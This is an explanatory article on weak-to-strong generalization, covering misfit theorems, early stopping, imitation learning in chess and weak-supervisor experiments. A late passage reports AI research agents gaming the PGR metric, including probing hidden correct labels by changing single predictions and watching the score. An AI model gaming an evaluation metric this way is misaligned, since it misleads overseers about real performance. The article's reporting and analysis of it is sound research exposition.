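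student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Suppose the courier firm wants to predict the delay on two trips, one in the rain with a brown parcel and one in dry weather with a red parcel. Any pair of predictions is a point in the plane. Rain adds three minutes and colour adds nothing, so the truth is (3, 0). The teacher predicts (2, 1). The student's input includes the weather but not the colour, so it always predicts no delay on the dry trip, and its predictions lie on the horizontal axis. The closest it can get to the teacher is (2, 0). Measured as sums of squared differences, the teacher's error is 1 + 1 = 2, the misfit between student and teacher is 1, and the student's error is 1.

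The student cannot represent the teacher's mistake about colour, so it does not learn it, but it still learns the mistake about rain. If a teacher consistently ignores damage to shoppers and the student is able to do the same, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement on that point.

The proof of the theorem uses the triangle between teacher, student and truth. Training puts the student at the closest point to the teacher that it can reach. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher. That step is always possible if the student's set of functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. So the angle must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances,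 which are the misfit and the student's error.

The set is convex when engineers train only the last, linear layer of a network, as is common. The student's options then form a flat surface, the angle is 90 degrees, and the gain equals the misfit. Charikar and colleagues found that the two were almost equal in tests on artificial data.

### When the truth is out of reach

Now suppose red parcels are fragile and do take an extra minute, so the truth is (3, 1). The teacher still predicts (2, 1) and the student still learns (2, 0), but the teacher's error is now 1 and the student's is 2. The misfit is still 1, but it is now the amount by which the student is worse than the teacher.

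Let ε be the error of the best function the student could have learned, which is 1 in this example. For a student with a flat set of options, a little algebra shows that the gain is at least

misfit − 2√(misfit × ε)

An improvement is therefore certain only if the misfit is more than four times ε. Charikar and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the bound on the student's error includes a term proportional to √ε and others that shrink with the fourth root of the number of examples, but they don't give the constants. In one of their tests, the same student learned from eight teachers to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. In all eight cases, the student's true error was larger than the teacher's error minus the misfit. The excess was 0.04 to 0.17, when the true errors were between 1.07 and 1.24. So the extra terms matter in practice, although the teacher with the lowest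 value of error minus misfit did produce the best student.

The misfit can be measured with the teacher's labels alone, but measuring ε requires correct labels. Without them, the two versions of the parcel example look identical. A larger student also isn't guaranteed to do better than its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues cut the data for the networks' earlier training from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the larger network learned a worse internal description of the data than the small network that taught it, and performed worse.

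### Classification and less tidy students

For yes-or-no questions, *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) replaces squared error with cross-entropy and measures the misfit as a KL divergence. Suppose two questions look alike to the student, so it has to give both the same probability of "yes". The true probability is 80 per cent for both, and the teacher gives 60 per cent for one and 90 for the other. The student learns to give 79 per cent. The average KL divergence from the truth is 0.068 for the teacher and 0.001 for the student, and the difference is exactly the misfit.

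This requires an unusual kind of training. The theorem requires the log ratio of the two models' probabilities to be averaged using the student's probabilities as weights, whereas standard training uses the teacher's. (In the example, standard training would also improve on the teacher, giving 75 per cent, but the theorem doesn't cover it.) The set of possible students must also be convex, but the average of two ordinary classifiers usually isn't a classifier of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore give the student k output layers and use a weighted average of their answers, which leaves an error that vanishes as k grows. Even then, a lower cross-entropy doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. In the example, the teacher and student both give "yes" the higher probability on both questions, so their most likely answers are the same.

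Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, assume neither convexity nor that the student can express the truth. The earlier example illustrates their idea. Three couriers guess that a 20-minute trip will take 16, 22 and 25 minutes, and their squared errors average 15. The average guess, 21, has a squared error of 1, and the average squared difference between the guesses and 21 is 14. If the teacher is a courier picked at random and the student always answers 21, the student's average gain is 14, which is again exactly the misfit.

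A real student won't exactly match the average of the teachers that could have produced it, so the bound for squared error has an extra term, proportional to the student's distance from that average multiplied by the square root of the student's own average squared error. Calculating the student's error requires correct labels. Xu and colleagues note that the average teacher generally can't be computed, but an engineer can approximate it by training several teachers and combining them. The theorem also holds only on average over training runs, so a particular student can be worse than its teacher.

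### Correction from neighbouring examples

The theorems so far measure the teacher's mistakes as a distance. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider where the mistakes occur. Two examples are neighbours if they are close in meaning, such as two paraphrases of a film review. Suppose the teacher mislabels one review but labels its neighbours correctly. A student that gives neighbours the same answer could copy that mistake only by getting the neighbours wrong too, which would make it fit the teacher's labels worse overall.

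How much this helps depends on a number c. If the student is right about some share of the correctly labelled examples, then at least c times that share of the mislabelled examples must have one of them as a neighbour. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and under some further conditions, the theorem is

student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + teacher's error × (1 − 3c/2)

If the teacher is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the student disagrees with it 10 per cent of the time, the student's error is at most 5 per cent when c = 1. When c = 0.5 the limit is 12.5 per cent, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the student improves on the teacher.

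Lang and colleagues tested this with a very crude teacher. It called a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier built on a pre-trained model that represents sentences by meaning. The figures below are for reviews that the teacher labelled, and take the worst of five training runs:

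| | Measured c | Teacher's error | Theorem's limit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

(The limits come from a tighter version of the theorem.) The student also did better than chance on reviews containing neither "incredible" nor "horrible", with error rates of 16 and 29 per cent, though it had trained on no such reviews. A student that only counted words could have fitted the teacher perfectly by looking for those two words, and would have learned nothing else.

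An engineer can test whether a student treats neighbours alike without any correct labels, by paraphrasing the input and checking whether the answer changes. Estimating c requires correct labels to identify which of the teacher's labels are wrong. If a teacher takes every ironic compliment at face value, it mislabels their paraphrases too, so c is close to zero and the student has nothing to learn the correct reading from.

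*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) builds on this and traces the correction to examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. Suppose a teacher recognises dogs only by their faces. It correctly labels photos that show both face and tail, and a more capable student can learn from these what tails look like. The student can then recognise dogs in photos that show only the tail, where the teacher can only guess. This works only if enough photos show both, and the teacher can't be used to count those photos because it doesn't recognise tails.

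### Stopping before the student copies the errors

A student that could eventually copy all its teacher's mistakes can still beat the teacher if training stops early enough. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the second learns. The student differs from the teacher only in having many more units. These networks learn broad, simple patterns quickly and fine detail slowly.

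Measure error on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, and suppose the truth is a single simple pattern. A small teacher that fits it as well as it can will understate it. If the teacher's error is 0.1, its predictions consist of 0.9 times the true pattern plus an unrelated pattern of size 0.3, since 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1. Suppose the student learns the unrelated pattern 100 times more slowly than the true one:

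| Training time | True pattern | Unrelated pattern | Student's error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.081 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

At time 5 the student's error is about a ninth of the teacher's. By time 500 the gain has almost gone.

Even with the best stopping time, this student's error can't fall below 0.01, the square of the teacher's, because the true pattern never reaches the student at more than nine-tenths of its strength. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, for any true pattern, the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the teacher's. A long chain of students, each teaching the next, faces a similar limit. A student whose trained layer starts from a good pre-trained state can avoid this limit, because it starts with information that the teacher's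 labels don't contain.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that the student's error can shrink in proportion to the square of the teacher's when the truth is a single pattern that the teacher is large enough to learn. The proof assumes that a simplified formula describes these networks accurately, and the paper's simulations support this assumption. When the truth combines several patterns, the best time to stop training can differ between them. In one example with 100 input variables, ignoring constants, the teacher's error is one in a million and the best student's is one in ten billion, whereas squaring would give one in a trillion. The paper concludes that a student can suppress the teacher's noise but "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent". If the teacher is too small to learn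 some part of the truth, that part can limit the student to a constant-factor gain.

Networks that learn their own features behave similarly. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study a teacher that is right only half the time on examples that contain just the hard pattern. They prove that, given plenty of data, a two-layer student reaches almost zero error early in training, while it still disagrees with a noticeable share of the teacher's labels. In experiments, but not in the proof, training until the student fitted every label raised its error back almost to the teacher's. With less data, the student fits the wrong labels by memorising irrelevant detail, which can be harmless or harmful depending on how many examples it has.

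In practice, it is hard to know when to stop training. In the table above, the misfit falls steadily through time 500, so an engineer who sees only the teacher's labels would think that training was going well the whole time. A small set of correct labels would reveal the turning point, but nobody has such a set for tasks that people can't judge.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, find the same kind of filtering in linear regression. They divide the student's error into three parts, which come from a mismatch between its features and the task, teacher noise that isn't filtered out, and the student's own training. Only the second part depends on how noisily the teacher learned, so filtering out more of that noise can't make up for the student having the wrong features.

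### Equal students and very strong ones

A student can improve on its teacher without being a stronger model or stopping training early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), both are linear models of the same size, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. The student does better than the teacher if and only if the number of teacher-labeled examples it trains on lies in an intermediate range or, in some cases, in either of two separate ranges.

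With fewer examples than adjustable weights, the student doesn't have enough information to reconstruct the teacher. It learns the patterns that account for most of the variation in the data and misses many of the weaker ones. If the truth lies mostly in the strong patterns, the student loses more of the teacher's noise than of the truth. With too few examples it loses the truth as well, and with too many it also learns the noise. How much the student improves on the teacher therefore depends on how the data vary, which can be measured from unlabelled examples, and on how noisy the teacher's own training labels were, which is harder to find out. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which additional teacher-labelled examples eventually removed this improvement in language models too, even though the student was much more capable than the teacher.

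This supports the LessWrong post's objection that a strong enough student with enough labels should learn to predict the teacher's mistakes too. In the parcel example, a student that could reach any point in the plane would learn (2, 1). The post suggests limiting the teacher's total influence, so that each additional label counts for less, but it doesn't claim that this would produce superhuman performance.

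A student may also need pre-training before it can learn from a weak teacher. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a type of target so hard that a student starting from random weights learns almost nothing from a realistic number of examples, even with correct labels. If pre-training has already brought the student close to the truth, the teacher's labels move it closer. This effect shrinks as the student improves, but the effect of the teacher's bias may not shrink, so progress eventually stops. The proof covers only students that start very close to the truth, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees in the paper's examples, though in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

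Yao and colleagues call pre-training essential, but Medvedev and colleagues get a gain without it. The results are compatible because the second concerns patterns a network can learn from scratch. For language models, the first seems closer to practice. When Yao and colleagues tested hundreds of saved versions of two language model families, early versions failed to beat their teachers and later ones succeeded. Being "close to the truth" is another condition that nobody can check directly without knowing the truth.

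### Average error and the worst action

All of these results bound the average error, which can fall even if the student does worse than its teacher on some inputs. In the film-review test, the student did worse than its teacher on positive reviews, yet the overall error would fall from 22 to 19.5 per cent if positive and negative reviews were equally common.

Rare cases can get much worse. Suppose a student predicts unloading time as a fixed number of minutes per parcel, and this is how unloading really works. Of every 1,000 trips, 999 carry one parcel and one carries 20. The teacher is exactly right about the large load. On the small ones it guesses three minutes too high half of the time and one minute too low the other half. The student's best fit is a rate 0.71 minutes too high:

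| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 5.0 | 0.71 |
| Error on a 20-parcel trip | 0 minutes | 14 minutes |

Every condition of the misfit theorem holds here, and the gain equals the misfit. The student is still wrong by 14 minutes on the one kind of trip that the teacher predicted correctly. If the prediction were a drug dose, an error like this could harm patients even though the student is more accurate on average.

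The average also covers only the examples that the teacher labelled, or others like them. A policy that uses the student's predictions to choose its actions changes which cases come up. Suppose half of its trips carry 20 parcels, a density ratio of 500. The student's average squared error then rises from 0.71 to about 102, while the teacher's falls to about 5 × 0.5, or 2.5. By the argument used in the quantilizer theorem, a density ratio of 500 could raise the student's error to at most 357. A proven gain over the teacher therefore limits the harm from a new policy only if something else keeps that policy close to the cases the teacher labelled.

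## Experiments with models trained only to copy

A model can outperform its demonstrators when something stops it from learning their mistakes. Even a model that copies them perfectly, mistakes included, can outperform them if, after training, an engineer changes how it chooses between actions. Chess is the cleanest test of this because a model can learn from game records alone, with no reward for winning.

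### Temperature and voting

An imitator normally picks its actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities it gives them. Engineers often adjust these probabilities with a setting called the temperature, τ, by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower temperatures favour the more probable actions, and near zero the model almost always takes its most probable action.

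Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect copy of an even mixture of experts can't beat the best of them, but that lowering the temperature can change this. The copy beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always giving the most probable answer would beat that expert. The most probable answer is the one with the most support among the experts, so a low temperature amounts to a majority vote.

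Suppose three players each choose between two moves in a series of positions, and each finds the better move in 60 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, of positions, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent, so the majority is right in 64.8 per cent. With 101 such players, the majority would be right in about 98 per cent. But if the three players always go wrong in the same positions, the majority is right in 60 per cent, the same as each player alone. Voting lowers accuracy when the players are independent and each is right less than half the time. For example, three players who are each right 45 per cent of the time produce a majority that is right 42.5 per cent of the time.

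A low temperature can even improve on a single demonstrator. Suppose a player knows the best of ten moves but picks at random half the time. She plays the best move in 55 per cent of positions, while a low-temperature copy of her plays it every time. A low-temperature copy of several specialists can also outperform all of them. If five players are each perfect in a different fifth of positions and pick at random among ten moves elsewhere, each plays the best move 28 per cent of the time, as does a perfect copy of the mixture. But in every position the mixture gives the best move a probability of 28 per cent and each of the others 8 per cent, so a low-temperature copy always plays the best move. Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both results, assuming that mistakes are spread evenly over all the possible answers.

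When the most common action isn't the best one, a low temperature does harm. At the couriers' junction, with net value in cents per trip as before, it gives:

| Temperature | Main road | Canal path | Arcade | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 72% | 27% | 1% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 87.7% | 12.3% | 0.02% | 12 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Lowering the temperature almost eliminates the harmful rides through the arcade, but it also eliminates the best route, the canal path, because most couriers don't take it.

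### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from Lichess, a free chess site that rates its players. They started from about a billion games played between January and October 2023 and trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million weights and learned to predict the next character in the text record of a game, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The records included the results, but the training didn't reward a model for winning.

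Each model then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three levels. The researchers had rated those levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play established bots on Lichess. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives the first a rating nearer 1450. The model limited to 1500 did not outperform the players in its training data. The first two models' gains are large, since under the usual rating formula a player rated 1500 should score about 95 per cent against one rated 1000 and 76 per cent against one rated 1300.

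They also start from a low level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports an average Lichess rating of 1525, with 5 per cent of players below 1000 and 10 per cent above 2000. *UniMaia* (2026) puts the median rating for rapid, a common type of game, near 1400. The 1000 model learned from some of the weakest players on the site and ended up about average by either measure.

A similar effect had already appeared in Maia, a family of programs that each predict the moves of players at one level. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, each version plays above the level it was trained on, because playing it is like playing a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out. The version trained on players rated around 1100 was rated 1582 in slow games, according to its Lichess page. That rating comes from games on the site,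 so it doesn't depend on how Stockfish was calibrated, although people who choose to play a bot may not be typical.

### Why two models improved and one did not

Zhang and colleagues first argue that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. If different players blunder differently, a vote removes the blunders. To check this, they took 100 games the 1000 model had played at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

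| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning | 37.8% | 39.95% |
| Move is Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Move is among Stockfish's top five | 56.3% | 66.9% |

The improvement averaged only about two percentage points per move but exceeded five in some positions. The gain was concentrated in a small share of positions, as the explanation predicts. The reported analysis covers only the 1000 model, so it can't show why the 1500 model failed to improve.

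The researchers point to diversity in players' moves as the explanation. In a sample of a million games from each dataset, they found that players' choices in positions occurring more than 100 times varied most in the set limited to ratings up to 1000 and least in the set limited to ratings up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 isn't just a noisy version of one rated 2000.

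This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from only three datasets, which differ in skill as well as diversity. The measure counts any variety, including different but equally good openings, whereas the theory depends on varied mistakes. It also leaves out much of the play that decides games, because most middle-game positions occur only once. An artificial test gives cleaner support. Five simulated experts labelled data using differently distorted versions of the correct rule, and a model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

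Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that removing noise helps outside chess, but they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result doesn't show that the models surpassed those people.

### Later tests with stronger players

*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) re-tested the released 1500 model over 1,000 games and measured a rating of 1733. That rating is on Stockfish's scale rather than Lichess's, so it doesn't prove that the model exceeds its demonstrators. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers rate chess models and found that no two papers used the same method, so their ratings can't be compared.

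Badanin also let the models choose only among legal moves. When Frisoni and colleagues did this with five of their own models, the average score against the weakest level of Stockfish rose from 64 to 77 per cent, equivalent to about 110 rating points. The original test allowed five attempts at a legal move, but these would have helped very little, because at a temperature of 0.001 the model would nearly always have produced the same move each time. The 1500 model may therefore have learned more about chess than its result suggested.

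Ratings within Badanin's report are comparable with each other, and they help to rule out model size as the reason all three original models stopped at about 1500. Another model of the same size, trained on Lichess games with no rating limit, scored 1873 in Badanin's test, 140 points more than the 1500 model. Better data or longer training can evidently make a model of this size play better.

The benefit of copying shrinks as the players being copied get stronger. Badanin trained a larger model on players rated at least 1800, and it reached 1837. Further training on players rated at least 2200 raised this to only 1890. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) avoids the problem of rating scales by testing a model called Allie against people. When it always played its most probable move, Allie was considerably stronger than players rated below 2100, but it lost 75 per cent of its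 games against those above 2400. Searching ahead before moving helped it match strong opponents. The largest gap between its strength and that of its human opponents was 351 rating points without search and 95 with the best form of search.

These results fit the theory of voting. Weak players make many scattered mistakes that a vote can remove, while strong players make fewer. Part of strong players' skill also seems to lie in calculating ahead, and a model that picks a move in a single step may fail to reproduce that.

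### Experts whose knowledge is known

Abreu and colleagues built simulated experts because, in real data, nobody knows exactly what each demonstrator knows. They invented about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts, and gave each expert some true beliefs and usually some false ones. The experts wrote short paragraphs stating what they believed. The researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs, then tested it on completing sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is". The experiments separate three ways of surpassing the experts, each of which requires something different from the training data.

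*Denoising* requires enough experts, and their mistakes must be independent. In one experiment, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and believed a random falsehood about each of the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, because about 20 experts agreed on each true fact while the other 80 believed many different falsehoods. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

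*Selection* needs experts who mostly write about what they know. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave experts different specialities, with each expert knowing 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. A setting α controlled how closely the experts kept to their specialities. When α was 1, an expert who knew nothing about a cluster never wrote about it. When α was 0.8, that expert still stated a fifth of the facts in it, wrongly. With enough experts and a high α, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it fell as α fell. Selection is meant to work even when non-experts share the same misconceptions, but the experiment, as described, seems to generate each expert's false beliefs separately, so errors cancelling out probably helped here too.

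Frisoni and colleagues trained a separate model to copy each of ten chess grandmasters, then combined the five best into one system that learned to rely on different models in different positions. The system scored just under 70 per cent against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1320, compared with 65.6 per cent for the best single model. Systems built from random divisions of the same games did worse, so Frisoni and colleagues attribute the improvement to specialisation rather than variety alone. However, when they allowed only legal moves, the combined system scored 78.1 per cent and the best single model 79.0. Much of the combined system's advantage may therefore have come from making fewer illegal moves. None of these systems came near the level of the grandmasters, who have an average rating of 2817 and should win practically every game against the same opponent.

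*Generalization* means answering questions that no expert can answer. One expert might know where Glimmerhold died and another might know who governs that place, but neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts, each within a single expert's knowledge. The model answered 34 per cent of questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37 per cent. Letting the model name the intermediate place before answering raised it to over 60 per cent.

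Abreu and colleagues explain this by a preference for simple solutions. A learner can memorise every combined fact separately, or it can memorise the single facts and a rule for combining them. The second solution is simpler when the combined facts in the training data outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the complexity of the rule. There were 80,000 combined facts and 54,500 single ones, so this condition held if the rule was simple enough. By this argument, the learner should switch suddenly from the first solution to the second, but accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added examples. Real networks therefore seem to combine facts less cleanly than the argument assumes.

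### Familiar moves in unfamiliar positions

A low temperature is a cautious way to improve on demonstrators for a single decision. If their most common action has probability p, always taking it gives a density ratio of 1/p, and milder temperatures give smaller ratios. By the quantilizer argument, the hidden harm is at most 1/p times the demonstrators' own. If 60 per cent of couriers skip a safety check, the low-temperature copy always skips it, which raises the harm by at most two-thirds. Rare disasters become rarer, and there is no proxy reward whose errors the model could exploit.

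Over a whole game, this limit becomes very weak. According to Badanin, the best model of human play predicts people's moves 57 per cent of the time, so a probability of one-half for the most common move is realistic. The 1000 model's games against Stockfish lasted about 38 moves. If the model always chose a move with a probability of one-half, then, given the opponent's replies, it would be 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) times as likely to play that particular series of 38 moves as it would be by copying. Typical human play doesn't limit the opponent's half of the moves either, because Stockfish chooses them.

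When the game reaches a position that no demonstrator has faced, there are also no votes to count, so the model's most probable move is a guess, based on similar positions, about what most players would do. This guess can be badly wrong. Chess records contain only legal moves, yet Frisoni and colleagues' copies of grandmasters completed only 78 to 87 per cent of their games without an illegal move. In the other games, the model gave the highest probability to a move that no demonstrator could have made. *The Chess Transformer* (Noever, Ciolino and Kalin, 2020) describes an earlier text-trained model that played well at the start of a game and worse later, when fewer of the strategies it had learned applied.

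In chess, a simple program can check moves against the rules and reject illegal ones before they do any harm. Most tasks have no complete list of rules to check against, so a low temperature alone doesn't guarantee that a model will do only what its demonstrators would do.

Abreu and colleagues' test questions never appear in the training data, so combining knowledge to answer them takes a model outside the demonstrated region by design. Naming the intermediate step helps with safety as well as accuracy. No single expert can confirm who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but one can check the place of death and another can check who governs it. This works when each step is within some expert's knowledge and the answer actually depends on the steps the model wrote down.

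## Experiments with weak supervisors

Researchers wrote most of the theorems about strong students to explain one set of experiments, which Burns and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2023. The question was whether a weak supervisor can draw out abilities that a stronger model already has. Each experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small language model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples.
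2. Train a large model on those labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, as a ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, the ceiling is 90 and the student gets 75, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

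### Results by task

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of intermediate models |
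| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers, without labels |

Plain training pushes the student towards the teacher's label on every example. The confidence loss adds a term that also pushes the student towards the answer it already rates most likely, so the student can keep a confident answer that differs from the teacher's label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, adding this term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

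On chess puzzles, larger students trained by the same teacher recovered a smaller share of the gap. Burns and colleagues got better results when the small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next, and so on. This chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

The results were worst on reward modelling, which trains a proxy reward to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Of the tasks tested, this is the closest to how people supervise models in practice. Extra training on the text of the answers raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.1 to 0.2.

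The students also learned their teachers' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, much as the theorems about early stopping predict. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.05 to the PGR in reward modelling and 0.15 on language tasks, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

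### Two reasons for caution

Burns and colleagues' set-up differs from the supervision of a superhuman model in the two ways mentioned earlier, and both could make the results look too good.

One possible limitation of these experiments is "imitation saliency", meaning that future models may find human errors easier to imitate than today's large models find the errors of small ones. In the experiments, larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though training rewarded agreement. This result is reassuring only if it also holds for human errors, which a model trained on human writing has had far more practice predicting.

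The other problem is pretraining leakage. The large models had probably already read good human answers to questions like those in the tests, and no such text exists for tasks that are beyond people. To test how much this matters, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach models pretrained on unlabeled images. The students still did much better than AlexNet. This shows that a student can surpass its teacher without having seen the answers written down, though image classification is still a task people do well.

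### Nine agents and one score

By 2026, researchers were using AI agents to try to raise the same score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a teacher with half a billion adjustable weights and a student with four billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then proposed methods, trained models, submitted predictions to get a PGR and shared their findings. In five more days they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

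One of the discovered methods, which scored 0.78, works like this:

1. Show the untrained student each pair of answers several times, with different wordings and in both orders. Record how strongly it favours one answer each time.
2. Estimate how often the teacher's label is right for different kinds of pair. The estimate depends on how sure the teacher is, how strongly and steadily the student favours an answer, and whether the two agree. This takes no correct labels, because the method picks the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
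3. Combine the student's view with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities.
5. Replace the untrained student's views with the trained student's predictions, and go through steps 2 to 4 again.

Suppose the untrained student gives answer A a 70 per cent chance of being better than answer B, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time on pairs like this, the odds for A are 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.3 × 0.6, which gives A a 61 per cent chance. If the teacher is right 90 per cent of the time, A's chance falls to 21 per cent. So the method overrules the teacher only where the teacher seems unreliable and the student clearly favours the other answer.

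The method therefore needs a student whose preferences are already informative before training. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited those preferences too simply, since they only had the model choose between A and B in a single word.

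The technical report identifies the method tried in production as the one above, and at least two others scored higher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, nevertheless calls the method tried in production the "most effective" one. The method that reached 0.97 has apparently not been tested in production.

That method did transfer to other tasks. With its settings retuned but its design unchanged, it scored 0.94 on judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code, where the best human-tuned method scored about half that. The second-best method, which relied on the untrained student's predictions, scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where those predictions were much poorer.

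The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one ignored the teacher and used the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out the correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR went up. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Tests on unfamiliar data from the same field wouldn't have caught every shortcut, because some worked there too.

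### Choosing which labels to trust

A weak teacher's labels are more useful if someone can tell which of them are right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate the probability that a teacher's answer is correct from the teacher's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the model just after it finishes the answer. The network learns from questions with known answers, such as a general-knowledge exam. It then scores the teacher's answers to other questions, and the student trains only on those with the highest scores.

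For the largest student on multiple-choice questions, with a teacher that was right 52.6 per cent of the time, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0 | 0.78 |
| Teacher's labels, chosen at random | 86.0% | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Teacher's most trusted labels | 87.1% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 1 | 1 |

Recovery, the measure that Uzunoğlu and colleagues report, starts from the untrained student instead of the teacher. The last column applies the PGR formula to the same accuracies. On that scale the student scores 0.78 before it has learned anything from anyone, because it was so much better than its teacher to begin with. A high PGR can therefore say very little about the supervision. (This doesn't explain away the agents' 0.97. Most of the baselines in that study, which included prompting the student without training it, scored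 only about 0.2.)

The filtered labels were statistically as good as correct ones in five of the eight teacher-student pairings on these questions, and better in one. On competition mathematics, students recovered 89 to 93 per cent of the gain, even with a teacher that solved fewer than 5 per cent of the test problems. In chess, one model family did at least as well as with correct labels in most pairings, while the two larger students in the other family recovered only about three-quarters of the gain.

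Filtering also works in a chain, where the smallest model teaches a larger one and each student then teaches a larger model. The last student solved 48.2 per cent of chess puzzles, compared with 44.1 per cent when it learned directly from the smallest model and 40.0 per cent when it learned from correct answers to the same number of puzzles.

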